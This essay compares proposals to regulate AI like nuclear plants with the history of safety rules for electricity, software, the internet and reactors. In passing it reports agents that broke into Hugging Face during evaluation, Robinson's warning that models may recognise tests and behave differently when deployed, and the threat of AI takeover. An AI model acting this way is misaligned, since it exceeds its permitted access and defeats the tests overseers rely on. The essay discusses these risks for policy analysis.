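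These divisions are flawed because the limit is a chance per year and the company heads' figures are not. Someone who says there is a 10% chance that AI will end in catastrophe usually means a chance of it happening at some point. Dividing that figure by a yearly limit treats the whole risk as if it fell within the next 12 months.

To compare like with like, we have to assume a period over which the danger is spread. If the total chance is P and the danger is the same in each of n years, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For a 10% chance spread over ten years, that comes to about 1.05% a year. The result depends heavily on the period:

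| Total chance of catastrophe | Period assumed | Chance per year | Multiple of a limit of one in 100 million | Multiple of a limit of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 | 1.05 million |
| 25% | 1 year | 25% | 25 million | 250 million |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
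| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |

A 10% risk spread over a century gives almost exactly the range that Russell quoted in December. He may have done a similar calculation, although Whitworth doesn't report one.

If a century is the longest period worth considering, correcting the units therefore divides the multiple by about 100 at most, which doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the 10% figure were 10,000 times too high, the risk over a century would still be about ten times the looser limit.

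Another mismatch is that Whitworth describes the company heads' figures as the chance of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could fall well short of extinction and so justify a looser limit. The estimates also mostly concern future systems. Russell told Whitworth that he doubted chatbots would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the full range of human abilities), so his multiple does not measure the danger of the chatbots then on sale.

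The meltdown limit, as Russell uses it, applies to one reactor, while the extinction estimate covers all AI everywhere. Roughly 400 reactors operate worldwide. If each had a one in ten million chance of a meltdown a year, the annual chance of one somewhere would be about one in 25,000. A limit ten times stricter for extinction would be one in 250,000 a year, and a 10% risk spread over a century would be about 260 times that limit. That is far smaller than 100,000 times, but no regulator would approve a reactor that missed its safety limit by that much.

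Russell's calculation is lenient in another way. He makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, but extinction would kill about two million times as many people as he attributes to Chernobyl. If the limit fell in proportion to the deaths, it would be about one in 20 trillion a year, and nobody could hope to show that a system met it. His factor of 10 to 100 is therefore a judgement about what people would tolerate.

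Russell seems to base that judgement on the risk from asteroids as well. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and put the acceptable level at about one in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the same limit for extinction but gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million. If Koch is right, the meltdown figure changed tenfold while Russell's limit stayed the same. His limit may therefore depend more on the comparison with asteroids, which threaten everyone and which nobody chose, than on the comparison with reactors.

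### What to do with unreliable estimates

The estimates from inside the industry are the weakest part of the calculation. Some people suspect that company heads talk about extinction to make their products seem more powerful and raise their share prices. Russell replies that Altman was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed, when he had no financial reason to, and that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies have signed a letter about the danger. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't make their percentages accurate. Russell admitted in his testimony that he did not know where the widely quoted figures came from, and he described a 25% estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu as simply Acemoglu's best guess.

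Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates this poorly grounded should not guide policy. Russell draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He testified that a reliable percentage is very difficult to produce, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He also said that nothing the experts say suggests the risk is close to one in 100 million. His argument puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that the risk is low.

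This argument is more persuasive than the multiplication because it does not depend on whether Amodei's 25% is right. If a reactor's designers could not say how likely it was to melt down, a regulator would refuse permission without waiting for a better estimate. But the argument needs a test for which technologies it covers, since people can imagine a remote catastrophe for almost anything. Developers' own admissions would be a poor test, because companies would soon stop admitting a danger if only those that did so had to prove their products safe.

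Some researchers who take the risks seriously also disagree with Russell about the timing. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but thought people had to start work on AI's vulnerabilities now. If she is right, governments have some time to work out what developers could realistically prove before requiring them to prove it.

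### What developers would have to prove

Russell wants a company to show that its system has the necessary safety properties before releasing it. He told NDTV that Amodei's proposal to slow down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, but he thinks Amodei is really asking for the same requirement. In Koch's account, the developer would have to show that the risk of losing control was below a strictly defined threshold. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell has also urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence". A regulator following that advice might tolerate a higher chance of a regional power cut than of a pandemic.

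Russell often mentions aircraft and medicines together with reactors, but these industries prove safety differently. Aircraft engineers work to a numerical limit and can test parts until they fail. A drug company tests a medicine on a few volunteers, then on more, and the regulator may approve it despite serious side effects if it does enough good. Neither method transfers easily to the danger that worries Russell most, which is that a superintelligent AI would take over. No company could test for that on a small group of volunteers. Russell compares such a system to an aeroplane that the whole world will board and that will never land, so it has to work perfectly for ever without a trial flight.

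Regulating AI like medicine would suit many lesser dangers, however. A company could give a new model to a limited group of users, look for harm and then apply for wider release, and the regulator would weigh benefits as well as risks. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun talking to AI companies about a system like the Food and Drug Administration, which he said would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

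A barrier at release could still come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time, and a company could keep a model from the public for months while using it internally. Russell appears to recognise this, because he also told NDTV that countries need guarantees that nobody can build an AI system that would escape human control. He compares this to the international ban on the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. His preferred means of enforcement is a chip that checks whether software is safe before running it, which he concedes will be hard to make. His proposal therefore goes well beyond a licence to sell and moves towards the nonproliferation that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

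### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues make a more modest and more detailed proposal. They suggest, for example, that a risk threshold might limit how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Such a threshold applies to the risk added by one system, whereas Russell's calculation covers everything that anyone might ever do with AI. No single company could be asked to bring that total risk below a limit on its own.

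Companies could use such a threshold directly, as most other industries do. They would estimate the risk of training or releasing a model and compare it with the threshold. If the estimate was too high, they would add safeguards and estimate again.

The alternative is to use the risk threshold to set capability thresholds. Analysts would first trace how an AI ability could lead to harm. They might conclude that the risk of a biological attack would exceed the limit once a model could guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure. That ability would then become the capability threshold, and a model that reached it would need safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back below the limit. Koessler and colleagues say that American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

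Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on the indirect method for now, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. A strict numerical rule would also tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. Companies would find it harder to disguise whether a model can carry out a set task, though they could still choose an easy test. Even in the indirect method, Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the decision without settling it. They would give the numbers more weight if estimates improved.

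One reason to set a risk threshold is that a capability threshold doesn't show how much danger a company is willing to accept. Unless that threshold is based on some limit on harm, the company can set it almost anywhere. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, but the agreement let them define these by capability. Koessler and colleagues observed that it was unclear whether the capability thresholds companies had adopted kept risk to an acceptable level. A risk threshold would also let companies replace a safeguard if a better one came along, as long as the risk stayed below the limit.

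Someone still has to set the limit, which means weighing possible harm against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to make the final choice. They ask much less of developers than Russell does. A company following their advice could release a model without proving that the chance of disaster was below one in 100 million, as long as it had tested the model's abilities and added the safeguards the tests showed were needed.

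### The calls of autumn 2026

David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants, helped build a system of this kind. He led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. He objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

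Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown, but that AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear plants. Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing an accident. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a million cases. That figure no longer holds if a single cause can make all three fail. Robinson warns that AI models are getting better at recognising tests and might behave differently in real use. A model that did so could pass three safety tests because it recognised each one, and the three tests would then give the company little more protection than one.

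He would bring in safety experts from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware notes that these industries learned their methods from disasters that killed thousands of people, so they are an awkward model for someone who wants to end trial and error. AI companies can adopt general habits such as redundancy and careful planning without repeating the accidents, but much of what nuclear engineers know about particular failures applies only to reactors.

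Robinson's essay focused on how companies behave. But according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he argued in a later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that government regulation is necessary and should resemble the rules for nuclear power or aviation. Engadget's headline about regulation therefore went further than the essay but was close to what he told Klein.

Others made similar calls that autumn. One of the researchers known as the godfathers of AI wrote in the Financial Times that governments should approach AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy (Rao, *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, 2026). In November Geoffrey Hinton, another of the godfathers, warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

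President Trump opposes government regulation of AI. On 29 September, days before Robinson's essay appeared, leading AI executives met him and promised to adopt internal controls and bring in outside analysts. These measures might improve the habits that Robinson criticises, but they leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Russell and Koessler and colleagues would ultimately give that decision to governments.

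### A rule for a few developers

Critics say the comparison fails because a reactor has one main use, while a general-purpose AI model has too many uses for its developer to study in advance. Requiring proof of safety for each one would stop most uses.

Advocates reply that the rule would cover only a few companies. Koessler and colleagues argue that the gravest risks could come largely from a small number of decisions at the leading developers, such as whether to start a large training run or release a new model. A regulator could apply the requirement to those decisions. A hospital using a small model to sort X-rays would not need a nuclear-style licence, although ordinary medical device rules would still apply.

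A regulator could start by using the amount of computation used in training to identify the models that deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act already does this, placing stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Computation is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training begins, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect guide to risk. They would use it only to choose which models to examine, then base the safeguards on tests of what those models can do.

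This largely answers the worry that every user of AI would need permission. It also makes the developer's task easier, because a safety case could cover only a few routes to mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, and leave out the many ways a model might give bad advice. Loss of control is harder to treat this way, because Russell thinks people may not understand how a superintelligent system could harm them until it is too late.

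The number of companies may not stay small, either, if cheaper training lets others catch up as quickly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. A rule based on a fixed amount of computation would miss a developer that reached the same dangerous ability with less. If the regulator lowered the limit to include that developer, the rule would cover more and more companies, including many that pose little danger. Requiring the leading companies to prove safety would still give everyone else some time to prepare, but it could not keep a dangerous ability scarce for long.

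## What electricity, software and the internet were required to meet

In New York in the 1880s, companies hung high-voltage wires over crowded streets for years before the city could stop them. This fits well with the usual account of electricity, that it spread first and acquired safety rules later. Britain, however, already had a safety regulator for electricity suppliers in 1882, the year Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York.

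### The wires over New York

The Brush Electric Company lit part of Broadway in New York with arc lamps in 1880. By 1886 the city had more than 1,500 of them, according to the City University of New York's online history of the period. Most lighting companies hung their wires from poles because digging trenches cost far more. Telegraph, telephone and alarm companies did the same, and a telephone wire that snapped and fell across a lighting cable could carry enough current to kill.

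The city tried to act in advance. From 1884 it passed ordinances to bury the wires, but businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, won injunctions against them. By 1887 the city's rules required companies to move their cables underground, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. The companies kept resisting even after a blizzard in March 1888 brought down poles all over the city. CUNY reports that Brush threatened to leave New York if it had to bury its wires.

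In April 1888 a broken telegraph wire that had touched a lighting cable killed a 15-year-old boy. On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed the lineman Charles Erdmann. Three days later John Feeks, a Western Union worker, took hold of a wire that had touched a high-voltage cable many blocks away. The current killed him, and his body hung above a crowd of thousands for more than an hour.

Mayor Hugh Grant asked the city's electrical board to remove every badly insulated wire at once. When the board refused, he ordered the companies to cut the current to the arc lights, which left the streets dark. The courts stopped granting injunctions, and over the next few years all the poles came down. Sullivan (1995) observes in *Fearing electricity* that most New Yorkers were afraid of electricity but found it impossible to give up. With no threshold written down beforehand, they had put up with scattered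 deaths, mostly among linemen, for most of a decade, until they lost patience after a few very public ones.

In November 1889, Edison cited a record of nearly 100 deaths in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*. He argued that the city's remedy, burying high-voltage cables, would only move the danger into manholes and houses, because no known insulation lasted. He wanted the authorities to cap the voltage, with a limit of 600 or 700 volts for direct current, which flows one way. He would have liked to ban alternating current, which keeps reversing direction, altogether.

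To support this, Edison compared electricity to a hazardous installation. New York already limited the pressure in steam boilers and inspected them regularly, and he wanted electrical pressure treated the same way. He added that nobody would suggest protecting people from a nitroglycerine factory in the city by putting it underground. Like AI companies' capability thresholds, his cap relied on something inspectors could measure directly.

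Edison also showed what his voltage cap would cost. Companies usually put forty arc lamps on one circuit, which required 2,000 volts at 50 volts a lamp. Splitting the lamps into four circuits of ten would require only 500 volts each but two and a half times as much copper, which Edison thought the companies should pay for.

Edison had a commercial reason to think so, because his company sold low-voltage direct current and was losing customers to rivals that sold alternating current. His company also helped fund Harold Brown, an engineer who lobbied for a 300-volt cap on alternating current. Brown blamed 30 deaths on the systems of Westinghouse, one of those rivals, but a trade magazine that checked could attribute at most two to them.

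Brown failed in New York, though similar bills came close to passing in Ohio and Virginia. Large power stations and national grids depended on sending power over long distances, and a 300-volt cap would have made alternating current nearly useless for that. This example supports the fear that early limits on AI would block its main benefits. Edison was partly right about burying the wires, since newspapers reported explosions in the new underground conduits, apparently from leaking gas. But engineers reduced such dangers by improving the equipment and the rules for installing it, without giving up high voltages.

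### Britain's early rules

Under the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, a company needed a licence, an official order or its own Act of Parliament to supply electricity to the British public. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, could make safety regulations that applied as if they were part of that permission. Local authorities could add by-laws with the Board's approval. Edison quoted these provisions with envy, because in New York he could not tell who had the authority to act.

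The Board of Trade's regulations under a second Act, in 1888, required overhead cables to hang at least 20 feet above a street, or 30 feet where they crossed one, with supports no more than 200 feet apart on a straight run. An 1890 law in the Irish Statute Book allowed local by-laws against dangerous wires, with fines of up to £5, and let courts order the wires removed.

Engineers also acted early. In 1882, when public electricity supply had barely begun, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians published rules for preventing fires from electric lighting. These were the first edition of Britain's present wiring regulations, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's page *Electrical regulations*. Britain therefore doesn't fit the usual story of rules following harm very well.

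The early rules may have held electricity back. Fear of shocks led to strict regulation of alternating current, which slowed its spread in North America and halted it in Britain. But safety was only part of the reason. London's local authorities also preferred to keep their own small power stations, even though a large one outside the city could have supplied them more efficiently.

Britain introduced electrical regulations for factories in 1908. Since 1990 the Electricity at Work Regulations have required precautions against death and injury from electricity in almost every workplace, in many cases "so far as is reasonably practicable". British regulators apply the same duty, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), to chemical works and reactors. An office employer and a reactor operator therefore have to meet versions of the same duty, although the reactor operator must also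 have a regulator accept its safety case before starting up.

### Insurers, product tests and utility commissions

In the United States, insurers did much of the early work on electrical safety because they paid for fire damage. They sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The next year he opened a laboratory with their support, and it became Underwriters Laboratories. Its staff test samples of lamps, cables and appliances, and manufacturers can put the laboratory's mark on products that pass.

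By 1895 Americans were using five different sets of wiring rules. Engineers, insurers and manufacturers met in New York in 1896 to combine them, and the National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. It has legal force only where a state or city adopts it, but most now have. Later editions added requirements as it became clear how people were dying. One of these, extended to bathrooms in 1975, is for devices that cut the power within a fraction of a second when current leaks, as it does through someone holding a faulty hairdryer.

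Electricity is subject to ex ante rules as well as ex post ones. An electrician must meet the code's safety requirements before anyone switches on the lights, and an inspector visits a new house before the power company connects it. Engineers wrote many of these rules after accidents in earlier installations, but the rules apply to each new installation before it is used.

American states also regulated power companies. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions in 1907 to regulate prices and service, and other states followed. In many states a company still needs its commission's approval to build a power station, but the commission mainly considers whether the public needs the station and who will pay for it. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) describes an Idaho law under which very large new customers, such as data centres, must pass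 a "no harm" test, where harm means higher bills for everybody else. Other authorities regulate the physical dangers of particular kinds of power station, and they are strictest with nuclear stations.

Americans now die from electricity at a low rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 150 workers killed by exposure to electricity in 2021, and the US Fire Administration estimated that electrical malfunctions led to about 300 deaths in residential fires that year. In a population of 332 million, those deaths come to about one person in 740,000 a year.

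This is an underestimate, because it leaves out electrocutions at home, fires in other buildings and rare large accidents. In 2018, for example, a worn transmission line belonging to the utility PG&E started the Camp Fire in California, which killed 85 people. The rate also reflects more than a century of codes and safer equipment, so it does not measure the risk Americans accepted when they first had their houses wired.

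### Software with and without a safety standard

Most software companies can release a program without anyone's permission, and their licences usually provide it "as is". American law generally allows a seller to exclude implied promises of quality if the exclusion is conspicuous, and many licences limit compensation to what the customer paid. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights. No regulator had to approve the update, and CrowdStrike's standard terms limited what customers could recover.

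Makers of ordinary software were unusually free of both kinds of rule, since they did not have to prove it was safe before release and could avoid much of the liability afterwards. Anyone who holds software up as a model for AI should defend this limited liability as well as the lack of a safety requirement before release.

Rules became stricter where software could injure people directly. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors, and at least three of them died. The manufacturer had replaced the mechanical interlocks of earlier models with software. After supervising the recall, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid much closer attention to the software in medical devices.

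Aviation has the best-known numerical standard. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, sets out the limits in guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which depend on what a failure would do:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Likelihood per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | One in 1,000 to one in 100,000 |
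| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | One in 100,000 to one in 10 million |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | One in 10 million to one in a billion |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Less than one in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from past accidents. They started with a rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gave one in ten million per flight-hour. They then assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided by 100, which gave one in a billion for each failure.

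The limit therefore allows more risk for the whole aircraft than for any single failure. If all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, an airliner that flew 100,000 hours would have about a 1% chance of catastrophe (100 × 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000).

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to the aircraft's systems, but the FAA does not ask for a failure rate for the software itself. Nobody can test a program for long enough to show that it meets the limit, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA instead accepts an industry standard of workmanship, DO-178C, which requires more checking of programs whose failure would be more serious. Software that could cause a catastrophe must meet 71 objectives, including tracing every requirement through to the code and testing every decision the program can make.

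The system also depends on someone classifying the failure correctly. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing did not class a false activation as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The European Union is now narrowing the gap between ordinary software and these special cases. Its Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who is injured, or whose property or personal data is damaged, must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively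 difficult. The maker cannot use a licence to escape this liability. The directive does not cover a business's lost profits, and it exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

The Cyber Resilience Act adds requirements that apply before sale. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of connected devices and software to report actively exploited flaws from September 2026 and to meet its main security requirements from December 2027. They will have to assess the risks before sale, ship products without known exploitable flaws and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Most can check their own compliance, but some makers of more sensitive products need an outside check. Neither law sets a numerical limit on the likelihood of harm.

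### The internet's lighter rules

People could connect a computer to the internet or publish a website without showing that it was safe, and they did not need a license for what they did online. Some equipment did need approval. From the 1970s, for example, a manufacturer had to register a modem with the Federal Communications Commission to show that it would not damage the telephone network.

American law also reduced the legal consequences for online services after a user posted something harmful. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress worried that such rulings would discourage companies from removing offensive material. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody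 else posts.

Courts read this protection broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user posted ads for T-shirts that joked about the attack and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and asked AOL to remove the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not hold the company liable, even for what happened after he warned it. Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal crimes and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. Still, an AI company that cites the internet as a precedent for early release and later liability is citing an industry that Congress shielded from much of that liability.

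The government was far stricter about encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. It also criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some, they write. Officials proposed that encryption products include a back door that would let the government read private messages. These measures came before most of the crimes they were meant to prevent, and they restricted the technology itself.

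In the 1990s, the export limit for most mass-market software was effectively a 40-bit key, which allows 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Like Edison's voltage cap, this limit used a measurable property of the technology as a proxy for danger. Faster computers soon made it a bad proxy. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations, so a product weak enough to export freely was also too weak to protect its users.

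In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on publishing encryption source code violated free speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules for most commercial products. Some exporters still have to submit products for classification or file reports.

In 1995, Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill against distributing bomb-making information. The version that became law in 1999 applies only to people who distribute the instructions intending them to be used in a violent federal crime, or knowing that the recipient plans to use them that way, so it doesn't affect most publishers. A similar law would rarely apply to an AI developer, because the developer seldom knows what a particular user is planning.

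### Electricity as a public utility

Some people see the comparison with electricity as a reason to regulate AI more. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) asks what it would mean in law for intelligence to become "a utility like electricity or water", as Sam Altman foresees. American officials have applied public utility rules to railways, telephones and banks, and at times to blacksmiths and grain elevators. Sitaraman says they chose these businesses by looking for a family resemblance and never had a mechanical test.

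The businesses he describes usually provide a service that many others depend on, and competition among them is weak. One company may be able to serve a whole market more cheaply than several could, or customers may find it expensive to switch. Lawmakers therefore used utility rules to prevent excessive prices and favouritism towards some customers, and to make service reliable and widely available.

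Sitaraman would decide separately which layers of the AI industry need such rules and which tools suit each layer. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Tejas Narechania, divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recommends one such tool, barring a company from operating in more than one layer, so that a cloud provider could not favour its own models over a rival's. The case for utility rules looks stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models, because customers have alternatives if publicly available models are only a few months behind the best, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate.

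These rules would bind companies in advance, but they would not settle how much risk to accept from AI. For example, a commission could set a fair price for a model without knowing whether the model would help someone make a weapon. In a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), Sitaraman and a co-author make a similar distinction. They call AI companies unregulated in the sense that few rules govern the structure of the market, although workplace safety and other ordinary laws already apply.

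Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) treats safety and fair service as one concern. It opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, then compares the models to electric infrastructure. But utility commissions spent most of their time on prices and service. A power company's duty to serve every customer on equal terms, if applied to AI, could even conflict with a rule that limits a model's most dangerous abilities to vetted users.

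Utility rules might still make AI safer indirectly. Sitaraman lists preventing destructive competition among their purposes, and an AI company's chief executive told Stuart Russell that the company was not slowing down alone because it feared losing to a rival. A company with a secure market would have less reason to rush, but it would also have more power, which is one of the dangers that worry Narayanan and Kapoor most.

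A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal adds explicit safety rules. As Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes it, AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and could own either computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. High-risk systems would also be tested in isolated government facilities before release. The charter and ownership limits come from utility law, while the testing requirement is much closer to how governments regulate medicines and reactors.

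### What the history supports

The usual account is partly right, since no government seems to have set a limit on the total deaths it would accept from electricity, software or the internet. Officials and insurers instead regulated overhead cables, household wiring, medical devices and aircraft, and they wrote most of these rules after somebody had been hurt. Britain's 1882 Act and the encryption controls are the main exceptions.

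Two attempts to restrict a technology by capping its power failed. A proposed voltage limit never became law in New York, and officials largely abandoned limits on encryption key length after they had left users with weak security. Lasting limits of either kind would have greatly harmed the public. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for rules on uses, although there are only two cases, and neither a shock from a wire nor a criminal's encrypted message could kill millions of people at once.

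The history also doesn't support releasing AI products without checks. An AI company held to the standards for electrical goods would send its product to an independent laboratory, and its customers might need an inspection before using it. If the company sold software for aircraft controls, it would have to meet one of the strictest standards in engineering.

Americans took 17 years to get from the arc lamps on Broadway to a national wiring code. That pace was tolerable because electrical accidents usually killed one person at a time. Anyone who wants AI rules to develop at the same pace is assuming that AI's early accidents will be about as small.

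## What nuclear plants and chemical works are required to meet

The first full-scale commercial nuclear plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, did not state how much risk a plant should pose until 1986, when about 100 reactors were running. Nuclear power is an accurate example of ex ante regulation, because operators needed a licence before running a reactor from the beginning, but it is a much less accurate example of an industry that has to meet a strict numerical limit on risk.

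### Licensing without a risk threshold

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, and left the commission to define the term. In a 1956 letter to Congress, the commission explained that designers had to recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents acceptably unlikely, and rely on containment and isolation to protect the public if one happened anyway. The letter gave no figure for "acceptably unlikely". According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk of an American power reactor until 1975.

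Nuclear regulators picked a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required the applicant to show that the plant would withstand them. From 1974, for example, an applicant had to assume that the largest cooling pipe broke in two and that a piece of emergency equipment also failed. It then had to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F. The siting rules similarly required the applicant to assume a serious release inside the containment building and show that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation, roughly 40 times what an average American now receives in a year.

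Applicants had to meet these strict numerical limits in advance. The limits covered temperature and radiation dose in a hypothetical accident, not how often real accidents would happen, so a plant could meet them all without anyone knowing its chance of a meltdown.

The method also drew attention away from accidents that begin with small failures. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, part of the core melted after a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) recount in *Fission for Algorithms* that the operators lacked the information and training to understand what was happening and deliberately suspended their most essential safety system.

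In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, suggested the same figure for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. The NRC began work on a formal policy only after the Three Mile Island accident, when a presidential commission told it to explain its objectives better.

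### The American safety goals

The NRC began trying out a set of goals in 1983 and issued the final version in August 1986. The main principle is that living near a nuclear plant should not add significantly to a person's other risks. Under the NRC's definition of "significantly", a neighbour's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and their risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying from all other cancers. Many in the industry had argued for 1%.

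The NRC's staff turn these percentages into yearly limits by multiplying them by ordinary death rates. If about five Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first limit is 0.1% of that, or five in 10 million. If about two in 1,000 die of cancer, the second limit is two in a million. Zamalloa-Chion notes that these baselines come from American death rates in the 1980s and that analysts have never updated them.

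Nobody can observe risks this small, so the NRC mostly uses figures for what happens inside the plant. The main one is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged.

| What the figure limits | Yearly chance for one plant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 5 in 10 million | Safety goal since 1986 |
| Cancer death of an average person within ten miles | 2 in a million | Safety goal since 1986 |
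| Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Working benchmark since 1990 |
| Large release before neighbours can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 | Working guideline since 1997 |
| Large release of any kind | 1 in a million | Guideline in the 1986 policy; the NRC stopped trying to define "large" in 1993 |

None of these figures is a condition of a licence. The NRC later wrote that the 1986 policy statement "was not a regulation". In 1990 the commissioners ruled that estimates of accident risk were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The NRC presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the ordinary regulations on equipment, staffing and design.

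The NRC uses the goals mainly to test its own regulations. Before requiring existing plants to install something new, the staff estimate how much it would reduce the chance of core damage. A reduction of one in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial, and the staff then ask whether it is worth the cost. The figures also affect owners who want to change a plant. If the plant's chance of core damage is above one in 10,000 a year, it can keep running, but the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same.

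In the 1990s American utilities set a tougher target for new designs, a core damage frequency of one in 100,000, which they called an "investment protection" goal. They had seen the need for this at Three Mile Island, where the accident destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. The NRC applauded the target but refused to make it a requirement.

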